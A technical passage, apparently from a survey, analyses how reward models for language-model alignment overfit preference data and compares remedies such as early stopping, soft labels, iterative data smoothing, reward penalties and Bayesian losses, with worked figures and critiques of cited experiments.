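A developer who can choose the pairs can come close to the limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons. For M = 300,000, the set has 774 responses. Noiseless labels then reveal the full order of the set. For large datasets, choosing the best possible answer from this set gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). This gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2, because the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M. If K is too small for this, the language model can pick the best of a random subset of e^K responses instead. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, each response's share of wins gives its approximate place in the order, and the gain grows at the same rate.

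Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow like log(pM). In best-of-N sampling, the divergence is about log N − 1, so N could grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data, or in proportion to the square root of that amount if one relies on the gain the construction achieves.

They warn that a larger budget risks overoptimisation, but gold reward does not fall in their own construction. Its reward model assigns each response the expected gold reward given the data, so proxy and gold gains are equal on average, and the gain levels off as K increases. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy's values depart from those expectations, which can happen when a network fits individual noisy labels too closely.

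### What the independence assumption leaves out

Reward models depend on learning about one response from judgements of similar ones, which is impossible when rewards are independent. The probability p partly makes up for this by letting a new prompt reuse responses already in the dataset, although real prompts rarely share whole responses. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise.

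The theory also fails to predict a rising curve for the experiment that accompanies it. The experiment's training pairs were disjoint, so each response appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, winning one noiseless comparison would raise a response's expected reward by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, and the gain could never exceed that however many comparisons there were. Any steady growth with M must come from similarities between responses, which a network can learn but the theory excludes. So although the theory suggests a curve to test, it does not explain why that curve fits.

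The square root depends on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. If the upper tail of the rewards were exponential, the largest of m draws would grow like log m. If rewards had a maximum, the gain would eventually level off. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four test prompts, and all four distributions were skewed towards low rewards.

### The experiment from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

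The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000. Every proxy trained for one epoch.

The researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 held-out prompts. They selected the best of N responses by proxy reward, for N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward at any N. They also tested exponential tilting, which weights each response by e^(r/β). This approximates the ideal result of KL-regularised training without training a language model.

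To each set of ten proxies, they fitted a constant plus a multiple of one of four functions of M. The table gives the share of variance that each function explains, for four of the ten settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
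| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows more slowly than √M. The evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M is much weaker. The two fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better when noise changes 33.6 per cent of the labels. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) predicts the gains significantly better.

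The functions log M and √(log M) are hard to tell apart because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range, where its square root is nearly a straight line. If both curves pass through the same two endpoints, they never differ by more than about 4 per cent of the total rise. A much larger dataset would separate them. Going from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons, another 500-fold increase, would add as much gain as the first under log M, but only 77 per cent as much under √(log M).

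Either way, increasing the gain requires much more data. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by 40 per cent. The actual percentage can differ because the fitted curves include a constant. For the theoretical limit, the percentage also depends on p. When K is large enough not to affect the limit, the increase is 37 per cent if p = 1 and 84 per cent if p = 0.01.

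Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the curve shows the effect of adding prompts. A developer with a fixed set of prompts cannot use it to estimate the value of collecting more comparisons per prompt.

Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the number of steps grew with the dataset, from one for the smallest to 500 for the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training longer. The four-epoch check by Gao and colleagues suggests that new comparisons matter more than extra steps, but it covered only small datasets and different models.

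The reported gains are also somewhat optimistic for practical use, because the researchers found the best N for each proxy using the gold reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

The experiment also trained each proxy for only one epoch, so it did not test exact fitting. It does not show whether a proxy trained repeatedly on the same comparisons until it ordered them all correctly would support more or less optimisation.

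### Why reward values matter as well as their order

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, but the e^(r/β) weighting in KL-regularised training makes the result depend on their values too.

In this example, the starting model gives four responses equally often, and β = 0.25. The upper row below shows the collapsed rewards for the log-sigmoid utility without a factor of 4, and the lower row shows them with it. The second and third rewards in the lower row are 0.697 and 0.303 before rounding.

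| Rewards | Probabilities after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% |
| 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 73%, 22%, 4%, 1% |

Both sets exactly fit the same ranking, and the trained models are about equally far from the starting model, with KL divergences of 0.60 and 0.63. Which row is better depends on how much the responses differ in quality, which the ranking does not show. If the first two responses are equally good and the other two are wrong, the upper row is better because it gives the good responses 98 per cent of the probability instead of 94. If the first response is much better than the second, the lower row is better.

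Multiplying every reward by 2 has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can adjust β to correct for the overall scale of the rewards but not for the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The scale still needs attention when rewards are unbounded, because if further epochs widen the gaps, the same β allows stronger optimisation than before.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the optimisation pressure can go towards distinctions that hardly matter. Suppose people would prefer one response to a good reference answer 99 per cent of the time, and another 99.9 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards, ideal training makes the odds of the second response over the first about ten times what they were before. A reward model is unlikely to measure such a small difference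 in preference reliably, especially if it was fitted to one label per pair.

The proposed remedy is to subtract the reference answer's reward from each response's reward and take the log-sigmoid of the result. This reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01 without changing the order of the responses to each prompt. In experiments with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, language models trained on the transformed rewards improved more at a given KL divergence than those trained on the original rewards.

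Reward gaps that are too small can instead make reinforcement learning slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that this happens when the rewards of a language model's likely responses have low variance, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles the bound.

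Razin and colleagues tested how reward variance affects training by compressing the gaps between a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. After normalisation, the compressed model had a variance of 0.11 and perfect accuracy. A proxy trained on comparisons of the language model's own responses had a variance of 0.63 but was only 66 per cent accurate on such responses. During six epochs of reinforcement learning, the proxy raised gold reward faster. With longer training, gold reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall, so high variance does not make up for poor accuracy indefinitely. For best-of-N sampling, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

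In the earlier example, the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0 have a variance of about 0.14. By this measure, the first set should give faster progress early in training, although it no longer distinguishes the best response from the second best.

### Accuracy as a predictor of results

If the proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of its gain is real. That share would be sin²(π(A − ½)), where A is the proportion of pairs the proxy orders as the gold reward does. The share would be 21 per cent at 65 per cent accuracy, 50 per cent at 75 per cent accuracy, and 79 per cent at 85 per cent accuracy.

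Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found exceptions to this relationship. They trained ten reward models, each with a different share of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy often gave quite different results.

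The shape of the gold reward curve also varied with the choice of gold model. Gold reward hardly fell as N increased when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15 per cent of labels flipped, even though accuracy levels were similar. The noise formula cannot produce such a fall, so other kinds of error must be involved. Test sets with more responses per prompt predicted the results somewhat better than sets with the same total number of responses spread over more prompts.

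Accuracy predicts best-of-N results well when the reward models differ widely in quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by using each to select the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, including mathematics and coding. The average task score correlated at 0.87 with accuracy on the paper's benchmark. The relationship is much weaker for preferences that differ from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO, depending on the benchmark.

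Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy mattered only up to a point for PPO. They trained the same language model with 17 reward models. The language model's average task score started at 54.1 and rose to around 60 with all reasonably good reward models that had a suitable base model and suitable training prompts, whether their benchmark scores were 49.8 or 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had a different base model from the language model's or had learned from a different set of prompts. Several of the reward models that worked well had been trained for more than one epoch, so a second pass over the preference data does not necessarily make a reward model worse to optimise against.

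## Training choices that limit exact fitting

When a pair has a single label, the Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the reward gap widens. A flexible network that trains for long enough also memorises labels that contradict the rest of the data. Developers can limit both effects by stopping training earlier, by changing the labels or the loss, or by collecting different data.

### Early stopping and one-epoch training

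Training usually stops after one epoch, but even one epoch can cause overfitting. InstructGPT's developers first shuffled the comparisons from all rankings into one dataset, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons, so one pass trained the model on the same text eight times.

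The developers then treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element, so that each response contributes to only one update per epoch. The overfitting stopped, and validation accuracy and loss improved considerably, although batching does not limit the reward gap. Batching also saved computation, because the network processes nine responses once each instead of repeating them for 36 comparisons. The loss for each prompt is an average over its comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that without this averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate training. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

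Song and colleagues object that the stopping point is arbitrary, and a simple case supports them. Take a pair that shares no features with any other pair and starts with equal rewards. Under small gradient steps, its gap Δ grows according to

Δ + e^Δ − 1 = s,

where s is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. If people split 55 to 45 on the pair, the gap reaches its ideal value of 0.20 at s = 0.42. If they split 90 to 10, it reaches its ideal value of 2.2 at s = 10.2, which takes 24 times as long. One label does not show which kind of pair it is, so no single stopping point suits both.

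A validation set makes the choice of when to stop training less arbitrary. In the experiments on PRISM and Community, validation results were best after one epoch. But the best stopping point can depend on the measure. InstructGPT's developers trained their supervised models, which imitate human-written answers, well past the point of lowest validation loss because human ratings kept improving.

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why stopping early works. If all options start with the same reward and each reward can change independently, one gradient step gives each option a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the first option wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second, for a net score of about 462. The third option appears in only one comparison, so its score is 1 or −1. The first option therefore ranks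 highest whichever way that comparison went, whereas full optimisation ranks the third option above it 27 per cent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a penalty on rarely compared options, but it actually pulls their scores towards the starting value. The second option scores about −462, so the third scores well above it, although the two are equally good. Early stopping also does not prevent reward collapse when responses share no features. After one training step, five strictly ranked responses have rewards proportional to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for every prompt.

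### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the certainty that A beats B with a target probability q. The loss becomes

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ),

and its slope with respect to the gap is σ(Δ) − q. The push stops when the predicted probability equals the target, at a gap of log(q/(1 − q)). For q = 0.9 this is log 9, or about 2.2, where the loss is 0.325. At a gap of 5 the loss is 0.507, so training narrows the gap again.

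A smaller reward gap between two responses limits how strongly a single label can affect reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty weight of 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 9, while a gap of 5 multiplies them by 148.

A reward model may be unable to match every soft label in a ranking. Suppose A is ranked above B and B above C, and all three comparisons have a target of 0.9. Matching each target would require a reward gap of about 2.2, but the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The rewards that minimize the loss are 1.63, 0 and −1.63, which give predicted probabilities of 0.84 for adjacent responses and 0.96 for A over C. These rewards are the same for every prompt with three ranked responses, so a uniform soft label keeps rewards finite but still allows them to collapse to the same values across prompts.

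Softened labels bias models that already average over similar pairs. If people prefer A 99 per cent of the time, labels softened to 0.9 average 0.892 in A's favour, and the best reward gap is 2.1 instead of 4.6. For a 70 to 30 split, the best gap falls only from 0.85 to 0.66. Softening therefore shrinks the gap much more for strong preferences than for weak ones, although the order stays the same.

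Flipping a tenth of the labels at random has the same effect on the average loss as using a soft label of 0.9. But soft labels should reduce accuracy less than the flipped labels that Shen and colleagues tested, because softening weakens every label slightly instead of making some of them wrong.

### Iterative data smoothing

A fixed target treats an obvious pair and a contested one alike. In iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, the targets depend on what the model has learned so far. Each recorded choice starts with a target of 1. Training then alternates between two steps:

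1. Update the reward model using the current targets.
2. Replace each target with (1 − w) times its old value plus w times the probability that the model now gives to the recorded choice.

The experiments with language models used w = 0.7. If the model gives a choice a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the new target is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. In the second epoch, training therefore stops widening the gap for that pair once it reaches 0.94.

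The effect of training on rarely compared responses depends on how fast the reward gap changes relative to the targets. For a pair with many comparisons, the gap changes faster and settles near the value that matches the observed votes before the targets have changed much. If a pair has few comparisons, the targets drift to the model's initial prediction of one half first, and the gradient disappears before the gap has grown.

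Zhu and colleagues prove that their equations for this process have only one resting point, where all gaps are zero, so training must stop before reaching it. However, the equations use one shared target for comparisons that went in opposite directions. The printed algorithm gives each comparison its own target and has other resting points. For example, if every target for A over B is 0.8 and the gap is log 4, neither the gap nor the targets will change.

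For the printed algorithm, the final gap on an isolated pair that starts from a tie, with small steps, satisfies

σ(Δ) + Δ/k = share of votes for A,

where k is the speed of the gap divided by the speed of the targets. Adding a penalty of Δ²/(2k) to the ordinary loss would give the same result.

| Speed ratio k | Final gap if all votes are for A | Final gap if 70 per cent are for A |
|---|---|---|
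| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.81 |

More comparisons raise k, so the gap on a contested pair approaches its ideal value of 0.85, while a pair with one comparison stays close to a tie.

To test the method on language models, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, drawing each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probability. They trained proxy reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The proxies began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but their test loss kept falling under iterative smoothing. They then ran reinforcement learning against the version of each proxy with the lowest validation loss. Gold reward fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary proxies but kept rising with the smoothed ones.

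Early stopping, here choosing the best ordinary proxy by validation loss, did not prevent overoptimisation. However, the penalty for moving away from the starting model was very weak, at 0.001. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, extra epochs of ordinary training hardly lowered test accuracy, but the two kinds of proxy still led to clearly different gold rewards.

The method needs several epochs, a second setting to tune and a large validation set. Zhu and colleagues found that returning to the best saved model at the end of each epoch helped, because bad targets from one epoch can damage the next. The method can also erase valid exceptions. Suppose a user preferred the shorter answer, but the model gives that choice a probability of 0.2 because longer answers usually win. The new target is 0.44, so the next epoch trains the model to favour the longer answer. This is useful if the label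 was a mistake, but harmful if the shorter answer really was better.

### Penalties on rewards and hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute reward models' poor generalisation to unseen inputs mainly to a growing spread in hidden-state norms. The hidden state is the feature vector that the network passes to its reward head, and the norm is that vector's length. In the paper's experiments, the length of the head's weight vector stayed near 1 throughout training, so reward gaps grew mainly because the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved apart. The norms also became more spread out, and their range shifted on unfamiliar prompts and responses.

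Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ × (average reward in the batch)²,

where the average covers both responses in every pair and λ is usually 0.001. They call it batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation.

This penalty does not stop the gap from growing. A pair with rewards of 50 and −50 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The penalty also pushes every reward in a batch in the same direction by the same amount, so it has no direct effect on any gap. The gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each individual reward, so it belongs to a different penalty, one on the average squared reward. Under that penalty, the gap for an isolated pair would stop growing at about 5.8 for λ = 0.001 and 3.9 for λ = 0.01. If the code used the printed gradient, the experiments tested a real limit on reward size, but if it used the printed formula, any benefit must have come indirectly,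 through the features that responses share.

Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback comparisons labeled by a gold model. They do not give the number of epochs. The table shows how often the reward models based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agreed with the gold model. These rates were converted from the published rank correlations. A new source is a language model whose responses were not in the training data.

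| Loss | Where the push on the gap stops | New prompts, familiar sources (%) | New prompts, new sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Never | 85.3 | 79.4 |
| Bradley-Terry plus batch penalty, as printed | Never | 86.0 | 80.5 |
| Hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ) | At a chosen gap m | 84.9 | 78.4 |
| Bradley-Terry with the gap divided by the length of the reward pair | When the two rewards are equal and opposite | 83.0 | 76.4 |
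| Bradley-Terry plus separate terms pushing the two rewards above and below zero | Never | 84.3 | 77.8 |

The batch penalty gave the best result on new sources for all four base models reported in full, but its gain over the ordinary loss ranged from almost nothing to 1.2 points. The ordinary model's score fell by nearly six points on new sources, and the penalty removed little of that difference.

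The hinge loss is the most direct test of whether a finite gap helps, because its gradient is zero beyond m. It did slightly better than the ordinary loss on some models and slightly worse on others, which suggests that unlimited gaps are not the main problem. The separate terms in the last row widen the gaps further, and they lowered agreement, as Hong and colleagues predicted. But these terms also force the reward for every preferred response above zero and for every rejected one below it, although comparisons within a prompt provide no basis for a fixed zero point. This could also explain the lower agreement.

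In reinforcement learning, gold reward levelled off halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates easy pairs from pairs with subtle differences. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent but reduced it on the easy ones from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent. The penalty evidently changed the order of many responses, but overall accuracy stayed at 70 per cent. The unpenalised model was a published one from another team, so differences in training may have contributed to these changes.

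A language model trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model at λ = 0.001 wrote answers about 40 per cent shorter than one trained with the ordinary reward model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the other model, a relative change that the paper reports as a "7% increase".

Widening the gaps can also help if the loss includes information about how strong each preference is. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort pairs into four levels, from a negligible difference to a distinct one, and replaced Δ in the loss with Δ − m, where m is larger for clearer preferences. The gradient of this loss always favours a wider gap, and a larger m increases the gradient at any given gap. Accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set rose from 60.8 to 61.7 per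 cent. The baseline was weak and may have been underfitted, since a 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.7 per cent on the same test. The labels also contained information that a plain comparison lacks, and they required an additional GPT-4 judgement for each pair.

### A Bayesian reward model

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what is known before seeing the data. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* takes example comparisons as input with each prompt and response, and adapts its scores to the preferences in those examples. It gives each response a utility u and a confidence score. For two responses A and B, the utilities and confidence scores define a Beta distribution over the probability that people prefer A. The mean of this distribution is σ(u_A − u_B), as in the Bradley-Terry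 model, and the confidence scores determine how narrow it is.

The loss has two parts. The first rewards the model for giving the recorded choice a high probability. The second is λ/N times the KL divergence from a uniform prior, under which every preference probability is equally likely. The paper proves that the total has a unique minimum at finite values, where the mean is (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ). The utility gap at which the push stops is therefore

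log(1 + N/λ).

This is the gap one would infer from a uniform prior and N/λ unanimous votes. With λ = 0.1, it is 2.4 for one example and 5.1 for 16, the largest number used in training. With 16 examples, one recorded choice counts as 160 votes. Each example increases the confidence that the loss allows, even though the examples come from other prompts and are not votes on the pair itself.

The paper concludes that the finite optimum is guaranteed to prevent overoptimisation. It does stop predicted probabilities from reaching 1 on training pairs, which is part of the paper's definition of overoptimisation, but it does not guarantee that gold reward will keep rising. If a label is wrong and the network memorises it, the optimum still scores the worse response higher, by 5.1 with 16 examples. Best-of-N sampling would choose that response just as it would if the gap were infinite.

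The experiments do not close this gap in the argument. The models trained for a single epoch, and the paper does not plot gold reward against proxy reward. In its one reinforcement learning test, a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 37.2 to 53.8 per cent with the Bayesian reward model at λ = 0.1, and to 51.4 per cent with an ordinary reward model, which had a different base model. With λ = 0.5, which strengthens the pull towards the prior, the score reached only 50.2 per cent. If overoptimisation was the limiting factor, stronger regularisation should have helped.

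The reward in that test was a response's utility multiplied by a function of its confidence score, so the theorem does not directly limit it. Multiplying can even change the order of the responses. A response with a utility of 2 and a confidence factor of 1 gets a reward of 2, while a response with a utility of 1.5 and a confidence factor of 2 gets a reward of 3.

The evidence for better calibration to the examples is stronger. The researchers reversed a share of the preferences in the examples, and a well-calibrated model would follow the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model also trained with examples, 0.25 for the Bayesian model without its prior penalty, and 0.10 with the penalty. However, the examples lengthen the input for every response. On RM-Bench, the Bayesian model needed 64 examples to reach 70.8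 per cent accuracy, about the same as an ordinary reward model reached without examples (70.2 per cent).

### More labels per pair or more prompts

A Beta prior is more natural when several people have judged the same pair. With a uniform prior, a pair with v votes for A and none for B has a best reward gap of log(1 + v), which is 0.69 for one vote, 1.39 for three and 2.40 for ten, so the confidence reflects how many people agreed about that pair. The Bayesian paper mentions such pair-specific priors but does not use them, because the data are hard to collect.

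Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels and must choose between labelling 30,000 pairs once and labelling 10,000 pairs three times. If people split 84 to 16 on every pair, a single label matches the majority preference 84 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three labels matches it 93 per cent of the time. But by the same calculation used earlier for flipped labels, the 10,000 votes contain only about 54 per cent as much information about the order as the 30,000 single labels. On the Anthropic slope, this loss would lower held-out accuracy by about 0.9 points. If people split 70 to 30, the votes contain 67 per cent as much information, so voting loses less information when people disagree more.

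Training on all three labels instead of the majority vote avoids this waste, since each label then contributes as much as before. But the developer still has fewer prompts, and so less variety. If a model trains for one epoch and averages over similar pairs, it is probably better to spend the money on labeling new prompts, unless suitable prompts are scarce.

Repeated labels are more useful if training continues towards an exact fit, because disagreement on a pair gives its gap a finite optimum. But a few labels often fail to reveal the disagreement:

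| Labels per pair | Chance that all agree, 70 to 30 split | Chance that all agree, 84 to 16 split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 60% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 10 | 3% | 17% |

When each pair gets three labels, more than a third of the pairs that divide people 70 to 30 still receive unanimous labels. Without a prior or soft labels, the reward gap between the two responses in such a pair can grow without limit during training.

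A developer could also split the budget, collecting single labels on many prompts for training and ten labels each on a few hundred held-out pairs. The held-out pairs would show how often people disagree, which would help the developer choose a stopping point or a soft target. Labeling 500 held-out pairs this way would use 5,000 of the 30,000 labels. A direct test of the trade-off would keep the number of labels fixed, vary how many go to each pair, and train each reward model both for one epoch and for many.

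### Changing the order or only the gaps

These methods differ most on a training pair whose label contradicts those of similar pairs, such as one where the shorter answer won even though longer answers usually win. The table applies to a network that is flexible enough to fit every label and, except with early stopping, is trained until the method's own objective is fully optimized.

| Method | Gap from one label on an isolated pair | Order of a pair whose label contradicts similar pairs |
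|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | No limit | As recorded |
| Early stopping | Depends on training time | Often as similar pairs suggest |
| Soft label of 0.9 | 2.2 | As recorded |
| Iterative data smoothing | Finite, depends on the two speeds | Often as similar pairs suggest |
| Batch penalty, as printed | No limit | As recorded |
| Bayesian loss, λ = 0.1, 16 examples | 5.1 | As recorded |
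| Repeated labels with majority vote | No limit | As most labelers prefer |

Soft labels and the Bayesian loss thus still let the reward model fit the preference order, and they would not change the result of best-of-N sampling from the training responses. They can change the order of new responses, because reducing each label's effect on training alters what the network learns about shared features. The RM-Bench results for the batch penalty suggest that such indirect effects can be large.

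In KL-regularised training, shrinking every reward gap by the same factor has the same effect as increasing β. A method does more than that only if it shrinks the gaps on contested pairs more than those on clear ones. This requires repeated labels or a model that has learned from similar pairs how much people disagree.
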